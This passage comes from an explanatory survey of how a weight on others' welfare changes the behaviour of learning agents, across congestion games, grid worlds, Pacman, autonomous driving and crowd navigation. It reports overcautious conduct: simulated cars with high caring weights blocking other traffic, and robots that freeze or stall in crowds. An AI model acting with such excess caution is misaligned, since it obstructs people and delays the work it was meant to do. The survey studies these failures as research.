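| Caring weight α | Worst case on general road networks | Worst case when all pick from the same machines |
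|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 1.33 |
| 0.5 | 2.8 | 1.14 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 12 | 3.25 |

On general networks, the worst case gets steadily worse as players care more about others. In the simpler game, it improves until α = 1, where every stable outcome is the best possible, and then gets worse. It remains better than the worst case for selfish players up to α = 7/3, a share of 0.7.

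According to Chen and colleagues, the rise on general networks occurs because one player's change of route may affect many others. A caring player therefore has more reasons to stay put, which makes more arrangements stable, including bad ones.

Three drivers are enough to reach the ratio of 3. Each has a direct route made of one long road and one short road. Driving along a long road takes 2 minutes for each car using it, and a short road takes 1 minute per car. Each driver also has a detour along the other two drivers' long roads and one of their short roads, and no two detours share a short road.

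If all three drivers go direct, each journey takes 3 minutes. If all three take the detour, two cars use each long road, and each journey takes 4 + 4 + 1 = 9 minutes. A driver who then switches to the direct route takes 8 minutes, but adds a total of one minute to the other two journeys. A selfish driver switches anyway, the others soon follow, and the total falls from 27 minutes to 9. A driver who weighs the others' time equally with their own (α = 1) is indifferent to switching first. Above 1, all three keep taking the detour, and the total stays at 27 minutes.

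Caring can do even more damage when people share the cost of equipment. Suppose ten players split the 100-point cost of an old machine, and a new one would cost 8. The first player to leave pays 8 instead of 10 and saves 2 points, but the other nine must now pay 100 between them instead of 90. When α is above 0.2, nobody leaves, and the group keeps paying 100 when a new machine would cost it 8. For n players who share costs this way, Chen and colleagues prove that the worst ratio is n/(1 − α), which grows without limit as α approaches 1.

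These are worst cases, and the best stable outcome can improve at the same time. Chen and colleagues show that, on the general road networks, its delay is at most 2/(1 + α) times the lowest possible. At α = 1, the best arrangement is therefore always stable, as the drivers' direct routes are, but the group may still settle into a worse one.

The outcome is better when each driver is too small to affect traffic alone and all care equally. Chen and colleagues find that the worst ratio then falls from 4/3 at α = 0 to 1 at α = 1 on roads where travel time rises linearly with traffic. This result depends on everyone caring. Hill and Brown (2024) report in *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games* that adding altruists to a selfish population can make congestion worse on some networks. They look for conditions that rule this out in networks that join roads only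 end to end or side by side.

The worst ratio also depends on whom each player cares about. Bilò proves that on straight-line roads it is 17/3, about 5.7, when players may care about some people and not others, with no weight above 1. If every player gives everyone else a weight of 1, it is 3.

Chen and colleagues know of no systematic study of which pattern is more common in real life, so the bounds are better read as warnings about what can happen than as forecasts.

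### Caring about each other's satisfaction

In all of these games, the weight multiplies the others' own rewards or delays. An agent might instead value the others' overall satisfaction, including the satisfaction they take in its success. Each agent's satisfaction then depends on everyone else's.

Suppose each of N agents puts a weight a on the satisfaction of every other agent. Agent i's satisfaction is

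Uᵢ = rᵢ + a × (sum of the others' U),

where rᵢ is its own reward. Adding this up over all the agents gives

total U = total r / (1 − a(N − 1)).

Total satisfaction is finite and sensible only when a is below 1/(N − 1), where N is the number of agents. The limit is 1 for two agents and 0.2 for six. At a = 0.19, six agents' total satisfaction is 20 times their total reward.

*Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions* (Bergstrom, 1999) uses the theory of *dominant-diagonal matrices* to analyse when such systems give each person well-defined preferences. In this case, the condition is that an agent's weight on its own satisfaction, 1, exceeds its total weight on everyone else's, a(N − 1).

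Jamison (2011), in *Games with Synergistic Preferences*, shows what goes wrong beyond the limit. Two agents have a reward of 1 each and put a weight of 2 on each other's satisfaction. If they keep updating, their satisfaction goes from 1 to 3, then 7, then 15, and so on without end. Solving the equation directly gives −1 for each, which makes no sense for two agents who are both doing well. It also turns their preferences upside down. The solution for the first agent is

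U₁ = −(r₁ + 2r₂)/3,

so an agent that maximised it would want both of them to do badly.

Below the limit, the equations reduce to an ordinary caring weight. Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2011), in *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games*, mention that this kind of reduction is possible under suitable conditions. Solving the equations for N agents who all use the same a gives

α = a / (1 − a(N − 2)).

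With two agents, α equals a. With six, α is 0.17 when a = 0.1, 0.38 when a = 0.15, and 0.79 when a = 0.19, and it approaches 1 as a approaches its limit of 0.2. So as long as the sums stay finite, agents who all care equally about one another's satisfaction never value another's reward above their own.

When agents differ, the caring weight α can also depend on the partner. Jamison describes an agent that puts half its weight on its own reward and half on its partner's satisfaction. With a selfish partner, α is 1. With a partner of the same kind, α is only 0.5, because only half of the partner's satisfaction depends on the partner's own reward. A caring partner that loses out is partly consoled by the other's gain, so, as Jamison points out, it takes less altruism to cooperate with a selfish partner in the prisoner's dilemma than with a caring one.

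A risk of feedback arises if a considerate agent receives another considerate agent's value function with the caring term still in it. If two such agents took turns retraining on each other's latest values, with weights above 1, their estimates could grow every round even if nothing in their world had changed. A designer can avoid this by applying the weight only to the rewards that others get from their own tasks.

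## What if the agent misjudges what others want?

In most of the experiments so far, the caring agent knew what others stood to gain or lose. An agent outside a simulation has to estimate this, and the caring weight multiplies any error in the estimate.

### Errors of size and errors of sign

An agent does a favour once α exceeds its own loss divided by the others' gain. If it overestimates every gain by a factor of k, each transition therefore happens at 1/k of the correct α. The earlier plan loses the agent 12 points and gives someone else 6, so its transition should be at α = 2. An agent that estimates the gain at 18 points (k = 3) adopts the plan above α = 0.67. A designer who chose α = 1 to weigh both sides equally would then get an agent that gives up 12 points to provide 6. An agent that underestimates the gain by the same factor doesn't adopt the plan until α exceeds 6.

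If an agent with weight α misjudges every gain to others by the same factor k, it acts exactly like an accurate agent with weight kα. A designer who tunes the weight by watching the agent's behaviour will cancel this error without knowing about it. If the agent exaggerates only some gains, no single weight corrects the error. As the weight rises, the agent may start to make a pointless sacrifice before it starts to do an obvious favour.

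It is worse to misjudge whether an action helps or harms someone. Suppose a robot chef can switch on two heaters for the next student. The chef loses 1 point for switching on the first and 3 for the second, which is further away. It estimates that the student will gain 4 points from each heater, but this student can't stand heat and loses 4 points from each.

| Caring weight α | What the chef does | Chef's loss | Student's estimated gain | Student's true loss |
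|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | Leaves both off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 to 0.75 | Switches on one | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Above 0.75 | Switches on both | 4 | 8 | 8 |

In this example, a selfish chef does no harm, and the harm grows as the chef gives more weight to others. By the exchange argument, the agent's estimate of others' return never falls as the weight α rises, so if that estimate has the wrong sign throughout, their true return never rises.

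It helps if the chef knows it might be wrong. Suppose it assigns a 60% chance to the student liking heat and a 40% chance to the student hating it. The expected gain from each heater is then 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 4 = 0.8 points, so the chef switches on the first heater only when α is above 1.25 and the second only when α is above 3.75. At moderate weights it leaves the heaters off, but at high weights it still turns them on despite the risk that the student hates heat.

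### Imagining oneself in the other's place

The simplest way to estimate what others want is to assume that they want the same things as the agent. Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, built this assumption into a deep Q-network, or DQN, which uses a neural network to estimate the values that ordinary Q-learning stores in a table. Their agent has two such networks. One estimates the agent's own return, and the other estimates a blend of its own value and someone else's. At each step:

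1. The agent takes the action with the highest blended value and receives its own reward.
2. It updates the first network from that reward and the best value it expects from the new situation.
3. It constructs an imaginary scene in which it and the other have swapped places.
4. It uses the first network to estimate the best return it could get in that scene, and treats this as the other's value.
5. It adjusts the blended network towards β × own value + (1 − β) × other's value.

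The number β is the agent's selfishness, so α = (1 − β)/β. But α multiplies the agent's own value in the other's position, which may differ from anything the other cares about.

In the first test, a robot shares a room with a cat that wanders at random. The robot earns 1 point for every step it keeps operating, up to 500 steps. When the two collide, whichever is above or to the right harms the other. The episode ends if the robot is harmed, but a harmed cat leaves the room, which removes the only danger to the robot. More selfish robots harmed the cat more often and survived longer. Less selfish ones learned more slowly but eventually survived without harming it. A 100-point penalty for harming the cat also reduced harm, but a designer had to think of cats in advance, whereas the empathic robot only had to learn that collisions were bad for itself.

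The second test has a robot, a human and nine batteries. The first battery each collects is worth 1 point to that collector, the second 0.9, and so on. The third column of this table gives the experimental result. The last two columns are calculated for a human who collects every battery the robot leaves.

| Selfishness β | Caring weight α | What the robot did | Batteries it should take | Combined points |
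|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Took many batteries | 9 | 5.4 |
| 0.5 | 1 | Divided them most equally | 4 or 5 | 7.4 |
| 0.25 | 3 | Took fewer than the human | 1 or 2 | 6.2 or 6.8 |

The human in the experiment moved at random, but the robot estimated the human's prospects as if it were in the human's place, collecting batteries as well as it could. It therefore probably overestimated what the human would gain. When the robot gives a high weight to the human's welfare, an error like this leads it to leave batteries that nobody picks up.

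Projection fails when the other has different needs. Bussmann and colleagues give the example of a robot that earns reward by plugging itself into a wall socket, which would do nothing good for a cat. Giving more weight to the cat's welfare would give the robot a stronger incentive to bring it to the socket. They also mention two people who disagree about whether a food is delicious or disgusting. They expect physical harm to carry over between agents better than most rewards. Their suggestions include projecting only negative rewards and letting the other agent signal when it has suffered a large loss.

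A milder mismatch may do little damage, because an error of a factor of two matters only if it carries the agent across a transition. Mohamed and colleagues trained agents that judge others' outcomes by their own rewards, then made apples worth 2 points instead of 1 to two of the five agents. The agents kept their weights from the original game. They harvested about as much as agents that could see everyone's true rewards, and their poorest agent did better. Neither kind of agent left more apples for those who valued them more, so seeing the true rewards made no difference to who got the apples.

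### Inferring rewards from behaviour

An agent can avoid projection by watching what the other agent does and working out which rewards would explain it, a technique called inverse reinforcement learning. In *Sympathy-based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Senadeera, George Karimpanal and colleagues (2022) combined this with a weight on the other agent's welfare that changes from moment to moment.

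Their learning agent first trains a network to predict the other's actions, and treats the network's scores as the other's action values. The other's reward for a step is roughly the value before the step minus the discounted value after it. The agent spreads these rewards over a list of events, such as eating a pellet or being harmed, and rescales them so that their sizes add up to the same total as those of its own rewards.

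To set the weight, the agent compares the two sides' prospects after its action. It subtracts its own expected return from the other's and divides by the largest such gap that any of its available actions could have produced. If the result is ρ, and c is a sensitivity that the designer chooses, the weight on the other's inferred reward is

α = e^(−cρ).

The agent therefore gives more weight to the other when the other is worse off. With c = 0, the weight is always 1. In the smallest of three Pacman mazes, the average weights at two important moments were:

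| Sensitivity c | α when Pacman harms the ghost | α when the ghost kills Pacman |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 0.39 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 16 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 19 | 0.01 |

Pacman, the learning agent, earns 50 points for harming the ghost and loses 500 if the ghost kills it. Senadeera and colleagues compared the sympathetic agent at c = 1 with a selfish agent, a fully sympathetic agent that counted only the ghost's inferred reward, and agents with fixed weights in between. The sympathetic agent harmed the ghost less often than the selfish agent and won more games, perhaps because always avoiding the ghost is easier to learn. Only some of the fixed-weight agents won often and did little harm.

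They also built two puzzles in which each agent collects its own pellets, and only the learning agent can open a door, at a loss of 1 point. In the first puzzle, the other agent is locked in. In the second, only one of its pellets is behind the door, so it benefits later, if at all. A selfish agent has no reason to open the door in either. The sympathetic agent opened it and still finished its own task, though it opened the door a little less often in the second puzzle. Some fixed weights led the agent to open the door more often but win less. These are the rewards that it inferred for the other agent:

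| Event | First puzzle | Second puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| The door opens | +10.8 | −2.3 |
| The other agent eats a pellet | +1.2 | +3.2 |
| The learning agent eats a pellet | −1.7 | −3.3 |

In the second puzzle, the agent's estimate for the door had the wrong sign. The agent still opened the door because it also inferred that the other agent liked eating pellets.

The bottom row caused more trouble. The learning agent earns 10 points for eating one of its own pellets, so an inferred loss of 3.3 to the other cancels the reward at α = 10/3.3, or about 3. At c = 3, the weight was between 8 and 12 when the door opened or the other agent ate. As c rose, the agent opened the door more often but won less often, and Senadeera and colleagues attribute the lower win rate in the second puzzle to this negative estimate combined with the greater weight on it. (The estimate may be partly right, since the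 game ends when the learning agent eats its last pellet.)

The later paper *EMOTE* (Senadeera, Karimpanal George and colleagues, 2023) kept the formula for the weight and improved the estimate. It trained a network to change the scene the other agent sees into one where the learning agent would choose the same action as the other agent. For example, if the other agent heads for pellets of its own colour, the network recolours them as the learning agent's pellets. The learning agent then evaluates the altered scene by its own values.

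In one game where the agents could harm each other, the older method failed to detect that the other agent disliked being harmed, and the learning agent harmed it about as often as a selfish agent did. With the new estimate, the learning agent did less harm and won more often. It did even less harm when Senadeera and colleagues wrote the correct alterations by hand. In one of the puzzles, the older method also inferred a penalty for opening the door, and its agent opened the door less often than the agents with better estimates did.

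### Caring without information

An agent may also know what the other needs in general without knowing what it needs now. Yoshida and Man (2024) studied this in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, using a simulation based on experiments with capuchin monkeys. One agent, the possessor, has food and can eat it or pass it to a partner that has none. Each agent's energy is high or low, and high energy has a 10% chance of becoming low at each step. The episode ends if either agent's energy stays low for ten steps.

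The possessor earns reward by reducing a measure of need. In two of the four conditions, that measure is its own need plus 0.5 times its partner's. Both needs have the same units, so α = 0.5, which gives a caring share of 0.33.

| | Can't see the partner's energy | Sees the partner's energy |
|---|---|---|
| α = 0 | Rarely shares | Rarely shares |
| α = 0.5 | Passes food very often | Passes food mainly when the partner is low |

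Seeing the partner's need made no difference unless the possessor also gave weight to it. Similarly, prediction without concern produced no cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma experiments by Albarracin and colleagues. When the possessor gave weight to the partner's need but couldn't see the partner's energy, it kept the partner alive by giving it more than it needed.

In a second world, where the possessor had to carry food along a corridor, too much food could harm the partner. Energy there runs from −1 to 1 with an ideal level of 0, and need is the square of the distance from 0. A meal adds 0.1 to energy, which reduces need from 0.25 to 0.16 for a partner at −0.5 but increases it from 0.25 to 0.36 for a partner at +0.5. A possessor that can't see its partner's energy can't tell whether a meal will help or harm. Yoshida and Man found that such a possessor fed its partner indiscriminately,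 at many different energy levels, and that the partner's need varied widely.

Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, then varied the quality of the information while keeping α at 0.5. The possessor now saw its partner's energy only through an outward expression, a list of five numbers. It learned to decode such expressions by comparing its own expression with its own energy, then applied the decoder to its partner. Other possessors kept an untrained decoder with random settings. The table shows how many steps the pair survived in the corridor.

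| Possessor | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Observes the partner, α = 0 | 342–356 | 295–368 |
| Doesn't observe its state, α = 0.5 | 2,147 | 1,628 |
| Observes the partner, α = 0.5 | 2,625–2,812 | 1,125–1,182 |

(The ranges cover possessors that observed either the raw expression or the decoded energy. In the middle row, the decoder affected only the reward.) When the possessor both observed its partner's state and gave weight to its partner's welfare, an untrained decoder cut survival by more than half. The pair still lasted about three times as long as a pair whose possessor gave that welfare no weight, which surprised Yoshida and Man. This benefit didn't appear in the simpler food-sharing world, so a bad estimate isn't reliably better than none.

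### Is a high weight more fragile?

If the agent misjudges all of others' gains by the same factor k, the size of its weight α matters less than how far α is from the nearest transition. In the simultaneous version of Craft-World, the learning agent returns the key whenever kα is between 0.011 and 1. At α = 0.1, it still returns the key if it overestimates or underestimates the other's gains by a factor of eight. At α = 0.9, an overestimate of 12% is enough to make it give up its place in the queue. At α = 10, it gives up its place even when it judges the gains correctly, and would stop doing so only if it underestimated them by a factor of more than ten.

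The more weight the agent gives to others' welfare, the more it will sacrifice for a gain that isn't real. If it wrongly estimates that someone will gain 4 points, it will sacrifice at most 0.4 points at α = 0.1, but as many as 40 at α = 10. The agent can also often be wrong more easily about whether a favour helps or harms when it is one that it does only at high weights. In Craft-World, a 10-point error would not change whether returning the key appears to help the other agent, because the gain is 90 points, but it could make the 8-point gain from letting the other agent go first look like a loss, or hide a real one.

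None of these experiments tests a range of fixed weights at several levels of estimation error. Mohamed and colleagues come closest. In Commons Harvest, the apple-picking game in which their reward estimates were weakest, they added an estimate of what each of the other agents would earn in future. With two of their three social preferences, larger weights then stopped the agents harvesting, and tuning selected the smallest weight tried. When they restricted what agents could see, they also tried one third and three times each earlier weight, and the best weight changed little.

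Accurate estimates of current rewards weren't enough to prevent failure. In Clean Up with the restricted view, the estimates correlated with the true rewards at 0.98 or more, but agents that penalised themselves for earning more than others harvested nothing once they also estimated others' future earnings. Agents that knew the true rewards harvested 573 apples without estimating future earnings and none when they did. (This penalty doesn't convert to α.) The main caring term of Alamdari and colleagues also multiplies expected future return.

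A high weight is riskier than a moderate one when the agent might mistake harm to someone for a benefit, or the reverse, but not when it only misjudges the size of the effect. A designer who doubts the agent's estimates has reason to lower the weight, so that the agent helps at its own expense only when it expects others to gain far more than it loses.

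## Do cars and robots among people show the same ranges?

A car joining a motorway has to guess what other drivers want, and those drivers react to what it does. When engineers add a caring weight to such a car's objective, the results broadly resemble those from grid worlds. A selfish car cuts in, a car with a moderate weight makes room, and a car with a high weight holds up other traffic. The weights at which these behaviours appear are less certain, because all the driving experiments took place in simulation and most of their weights don't convert cleanly to α. The tests with people involve a robot in a cafeteria and some online games.

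### A car that leaves a gap

Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, gave a simulated car a cost to minimise:

own cost + λ_c × max(0, human driver's cost − that driver's cost in an alternative world).

The second term counts only losses, so the car gets no credit for helping. The weight λ_c would equal α if a point of cost meant the same for both drivers. But each driver's cost function has its own weights for speed, comfort and safety, so λ_c can't be converted to α.

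In one scenario, the car moves into the lane of a human driver travelling at the same speed. A selfish car squeezes in front, and the human brakes. As λ_c rises, the car leaves a larger gap and the human brakes less, until the gap is large enough for the human to keep a steady speed.

This change is gradual because a gap can have any width. Suppose the human needs 10 metres to avoid braking, the car's cost is the square of the gap x that it leaves, and the human's cost is the square of the shortfall. The car then minimises

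x² + α(10 − x)²,

which gives x = 10α/(1 + α), or 10 times the caring share. It leaves 2 metres at α = 0.25, 5 metres at α = 1 and about 9 metres at α = 10. The car starts to make room at any weight above zero, because the first few centimetres lose it almost nothing.

A choice between two distinct manoeuvres brings back the steps. When both cars started slightly faster, the selfish car accelerated and cut in, while the courteous one slowed down and merged behind the human. At a junction, the selfish car turned left across the human's path, and the courteous one waited in the middle until the human had passed. (Two drivers this courteous could end up in the contest of politeness described earlier.)

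At high weights, the car started to obstruct a third driver. The car had to use the oncoming lane to get round a blockage while a human driver approached in that lane and a third driver waited behind. When λ_c was high enough, the courteous car backed up to stop the third driver from getting in the human's way, and only then finished its own manoeuvre. Its objective did not include the third driver's welfare, much as the agent in the garden experiment gave little weight to the people its fence would delay. Sun and colleagues concede that this behaviour may not be practical on real roads.

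The alternative world in the formula can matter more than the weight. Suppose a human wants to turn right into the path of the courteous car. If the car measures the human's inconvenience against a world in which the car isn't there, it slows down and lets the human go first. If it uses a world in which it keeps its speed, the human would have had to wait anyway, so the car counts going first as no inconvenience to the human and doesn't give way at any weight.

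### The weights of human drivers

Sun and colleagues also fitted their formula to 100 real lane changes on a Californian motorway and tested it on another 53. With the courtesy term, the predicted paths were closer to the real ones. The fitted weight on courtesy was 98,900, compared with 1 for distance to the target lane and 67,000 for sudden changes in acceleration. The size of the courtesy weight mostly reflects the units of the courtesy term, so it doesn't mean that drivers care about each other 98,900 times as much as about themselves.

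Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, used the angle scale, where α = tan θ. They learned a reward function from recorded traffic, then searched for the angle that best fit each driver's movements in 92 merges on another Californian motorway. The table gives the error in predicting the drivers' positions, relative to a model in which drivers don't react to each other.

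| Model of the other drivers | Relative error |
|---|---|
| No reaction to each other | 1.00 |
| React, all selfish (0°) | 0.95 |
| React, best fixed angle for each merge | 0.82 |
| React, angle estimated continuously | 0.75 |

Some of the improvement in the last two rows is expected, since an adjustable angle gives the model more freedom to fit the data. Merging drivers came out as more competitive than those already in the lane.

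In one merge, the driver in the target lane left no room at first and seemed selfish. About three seconds later the driver dropped back, which raised the estimated angle, then closed the gap after the merge and seemed selfish again. The driver's concern for others may have changed that quickly, or it may have stayed the same while making room became easier in a way the learned reward function didn't capture.

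In a left turn simulated by Schwarting and colleagues, two oncoming cars with selfish settings drove on and a third with an altruistic setting slowed down, letting the autonomous car cross. They did not measure how traffic flows at different social value orientation angles.

The simulated human drivers in other studies have caring weights too. A standard model of lane changing, called MOBIL, has a driver change lanes if

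own gain in acceleration + p × (gain of the drivers behind)

exceeds a threshold. The driver's own gain has a weight of 1, so the politeness factor p is already α, measured in units of acceleration. Valiente, Toghi and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Adaptability of Reinforcement Learning based Cooperative Autonomous Driving*, set p to 0 for aggressive drivers, 0.3 for moderate ones and 1 for conservative ones. Suppose changing lanes gains a driver 0.7 m/s² and loses the driver behind 1 m/s². With the moderate driver's threshold of 0.1, the change is worthwhile at any α below 0.6, so the moderate driver pulls out. The conservative driver stays put.

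### Where traffic as a whole does best

In *Social Coordination and Altruism in Autonomous Driving*, Toghi, Valiente and colleagues (2021) trained four autonomous cars to share a simulated motorway with 20 human drivers while another vehicle tried to join from a ramp. Vehicles can't stop on the ramp, so one that fails to merge hits the barrier at the end. The researchers designed the scenario so that no car could open a large enough gap alone.

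Each car's objective is cos φ × its own reward + sin φ × a mixture of the rewards of the other autonomous cars and the human drivers. An equal mixture multiplies each group's rewards by a further 0.71, so an angle of 45° gives a caring weight of about 0.71 instead of 1. The weight on a human driver's ordinary reward also shrinks with distance, so no single α describes the whole objective.

The others' reward also includes a bonus of 0.5 for a successful merge, and Toghi and colleagues say that this bonus dominates what the cars learn. That probably puts the first transition at a small angle. Suppose a car loses 0.05 points by making room, and the other cars do what the merge requires of them. The car then makes room when 0.71 × 0.5 × tan φ exceeds 0.05, which happens above about 8°.

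These are the results for a merging vehicle with a human driver:

| Autonomous cars | Failed merges | Episodes with a crash | Average distance travelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| All selfish | Most | Most | – |
| All care about each other, not about humans | Most | Most | – |
| One cares about everyone | 74.4% | 74.5% | 268.5 m |
| All care about everyone | 12.2% | 12.8% | 334.4 m |

In the third row, raising the weight that the one car gives to others' welfare probably wouldn't help. That weight multiplies the merging driver's gain, which is close to zero unless the other cars also make room.

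The researchers then varied the angle from 0° to 90° and scored each setting by its crashes and failed merges, counted equally. The best angle was between the two extremes.

Traffic probably does worse at the top of the range because the car's own reward, which teaches it to drive fast and smoothly, no longer counts at 90°. Toghi, Valiente and colleagues (2021) predicted in a companion study, *Cooperative Autonomous Vehicles that Sympathize with Human Drivers*, that too much altruism would interfere with learning basic driving skills.

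The other reason is that very caring cars block the road. The companion study compared cars with a low and a high weight on human drivers. The car with the low weight braked briefly to hold back the traffic behind it, then sped up and passed the merging vehicle. The car with the high weight stayed slow and kept the vehicles behind it waiting until the merge was safe. The merging vehicle got in either way, so the extra delay achieved little beyond a larger safety margin. (The study describes the cars by the ratio of their weight on humans to their combined weight on themselves and other autonomous cars. The caring weight towards humans is at least as high as this ratio.)

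Some blocking helps traffic. At the best angle, both the human drivers and the autonomous cars travelled further on average than they did among selfish cars, even though one car had slowed down the vehicles behind it. But the objective may encourage too much blocking. It gives less weight to drivers far back in the queue than to nearby ones, while the bonus for the merge doesn't shrink with distance. A car that raises its weight on others therefore still underestimates the delay it causes.

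Valiente and colleagues extended the method to motorway exits and more aggressive human drivers, and they too describe a point between the extremes as better than either. They also added a check that rejects any manoeuvre likely to cause an imminent collision, whatever the angle. The check doesn't require the safest manoeuvre available, because that could make the car so cautious that it disrupts traffic. *RACE-SM* (2024) includes the angle in the reward of a car that is itself merging, with the same range of 0° to 90°.

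### When every path looks harmful

A robot in a crowd can stop even when it gives moderate weight to the welfare of others. Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the Robot*, describe the *freezing robot problem*, in which the planner judges every path forward unsafe once the surroundings become complex enough, so the robot stops or makes unnecessary manoeuvres.

One cause is uncertainty about how people will move. The further ahead in time the robot predicts, the larger the area in which each person might be. In a dense crowd, these areas grow until they overlap and cover the floor ahead.

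An agent freezes when λ exceeds the largest ratio of reward to penalty among its plans, and uncertain predictions raise the penalty of every plan at once. Suppose a robot earns 10 points for passing between two people, and λ multiplies the chance that at least one of them gets in its way. In the first three rows of this table, a person gets in the way by moving half a metre towards the robot's path, and the standard deviation shown measures the robot's uncertainty about each person's sideways movement. In the last two rows, the gap is too narrow for the robot unless somebody moves.

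| What the robot expects | Chance of a collision | Freezes above λ |
|---|---|---|
| Wide gap, uncertainty of 0.2 m | 1.2% | about 800 |
| Wide gap, uncertainty of 0.5 m | 29% | 34 |
| Wide gap, uncertainty of 1 m | 52% | 19 |
| Narrow gap, perfect prediction, nobody makes way | 100% | 10 |
| Narrow gap, perfect prediction, people make way 95% of the time | 5% | 200 |

At λ = 100, the robot goes through in the first and last rows and freezes in the other three. Going from the first row to the second has the same effect as multiplying λ by about 24. A robot with a caring weight on people's losses would freeze in the same way, because it would expect every path to hurt someone.

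The fourth row shows why better prediction isn't enough to stop a robot from freezing. Trautman and Krause argue that uncertainty has little to do with the problem. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) treats uncertainty as one of the causes, but agrees that a robot can freeze even if it knows exactly where everyone will walk. People get through a crowd by making room for each other, and a robot that ignores this will find no way through.

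Trautman, Ma and colleagues, in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, tested this with a real robot. Their planner predicts the paths of the people and the robot together. It starts with a separate prediction for each person, then lowers the probability of any combination in which two paths come close together. The robot finds the most probable combination, takes the first step of its own path, and repeats the calculation with new observations. The planner therefore predicts that people will adjust to the robot as it adjusts to them.

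The robot had to travel six metres through a university cafeteria at lunchtime. Over about three months, it completed 488 runs with different planners. A planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the best cooperative planner. A simpler planner that only reacted to nearby obstacles failed at densities above 0.55 people per square metre. At nearly one person per square metre, the cooperative planner did about as well as a human operating the robot by remote control.

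People also had to notice the robot before they could make way for it. The first version was almost invisible to diners in a crowd, so the researchers gave it a body about the size of a human torso, a tablet for a face and a sun hat. An operator stayed within a few metres for safety and probably influenced the crowd too. The trial compared ways of predicting people rather than different weights on their welfare, so it doesn't show at what weight the robot would freeze.

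A robot that relies on people making way may overestimate how often they will. Suppose that, in the last row of the table, people make way only half the time. At λ = 100, the robot still goes ahead because it calculates an expected penalty of 5, but the true expected penalty is 50. Sun and colleagues describe a similar problem with cars. Planners that predicted what other drivers would do and stayed out of their way were too cautious, while newer ones that predict how drivers will react have started to cut people off and edge forward at junctions. Sun and colleagues introduced the courtesy term to counter this behaviour.

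Excessive caution isn't safe on a road either. Schwarting and colleagues cite an analysis of crashes involving autonomous cars in California. In 57% of them, a human driver had hit the autonomous car from behind, and many of those crashes happened because the car did something the driver didn't expect.

### Caring because people can refuse

So far the weight has served other people's interests, but Shapira and Azaria (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Agents for Interacting with Humans*, used it to increase the agent's own score. Their agent maximises β × own score + (1 − β) × the person's score, so α = (1 − β)/β.

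They tested it with people recruited online. In the first game, the agent and a person start at opposite ends of a narrow road and have to swap places. Either can step into a lower row to let the other pass, but can't move forward there. Each player gains 30 points for arriving and loses 1 for every step before that, and both lose 100 if they collide.

| β | Caring weight α | Caring share s | Agent's average score | Person's average score |
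|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −5.33 | −6.03 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | −2.35 | −4.09 |
| 0.13 | 6.7 | 0.87 | 15.87 | 17.12 |
| 0 | ∞ | 1 | Never arrives | – |

The wholly altruistic agent steps aside at the start and stays there. The person's destination is the square directly above it, so once the person arrives, the agent is stuck.

Both players did best at α = 6.7. The total should peak at α = 1 for an agent that predicts others correctly, but this agent relied on a rough model of human behaviour that didn't. A plan that is best for the agent according to such a model may go badly wrong when the person does something else. Shapira and Azaria argue that people tend to depart from the model in ways that benefit themselves, so a plan that also benefits the person is less likely to fail.

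They chose β with a formula. Let μ be the accuracy of the model of human behaviour and ρ the correlation between the two players' scores. They assume that the model becomes less accurate as the agent becomes more selfish, falling to half its accuracy at β = 1. The agent's expected gain is then proportional to

β(1 − β/2)μ + (1 − β)ρ,

which is highest at β = 1 − ρ/μ. On the common scale, this is

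α = ρ/(μ − ρ).

If the model is 80% accurate, α is 1 when the correlation is 0.4 and 0 when there is no correlation. The formula stops working as ρ approaches μ, because α goes to infinity and the agent never crosses the road. The agent in the experiment, with a share of 0.87, was already fairly close to that point.

In the second game, an agent and a person clean up five pieces of dirt. A player loses 5 points for moving and 1 for standing still, but both gain 100 once everything is clean, so each would prefer the other to do the work. The formula gave weights of α = 1.39, 0.35 and 0.63 on three different boards. Averaged over the boards, the caring agent scored 1.19 and its human partners 0.64, while a selfish learning agent scored 1.10 and its partners 0.11. People stood still about nine times per game with the selfish agent and about once with the caring one. The caring agent scored only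 about 8% more than the selfish one, since people usually finished the cleaning even when the agent didn't help.

Shapira and Azaria compare their agent with an earlier one called SAP, which Azaria and colleagues built to give advice. People tended to ignore advice from a selfish adviser. SAP therefore recommends whatever best satisfies a mixture of its own preferences and the user's, and its designers chose the mixture that earned SAP the most in simulations of human behaviour.

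A moderate weight can be best for the adviser. For example, suppose it can recommend one of three routes, and users are more likely to accept a route that suits them.

| Route | Adviser's gain if accepted | User's gain if accepted | Chance of acceptance | Adviser's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 20% | 2.0 |
| B | 7 | 4 | 60% | 4.2 |
| C | 3 | 6 | 90% | 2.7 |

An adviser that compares only the gains from each recommendation if it is accepted will recommend A when its weight on others' welfare (α) is below 0.75, B when α is between 0.75 and 2, and C when α is above 2. The adviser earns most when it recommends B, so even a designer who cares only about the adviser's earnings would give it a weight between 0.75 and 2.

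An adviser that knew how likely users were to accept each recommendation could choose B without any caring weight, by maximising its own expected gain. The weight substitutes for that knowledge, and it is useful only because users can refuse. If they had to accept every recommendation, the adviser would earn 10 points by recommending A, and a designer interested only in earnings would set α to zero.

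## Do language models show the same ranges?

A deployed language model usually has no single caring weight. Developers train it on many kinds of examples and feedback, and any concern it shows for other people comes from all of them together. As Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, point out, a model that learns from people's rankings of its answers picks up values that nobody has written down. Nobody can therefore turn α from 0 to 1 in a finished chatbot and watch what changes. Researchers can adjust four other quantities that come close:

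| Adjustable quantity | What it multiplies | Converts to α? |
|---|---|---|
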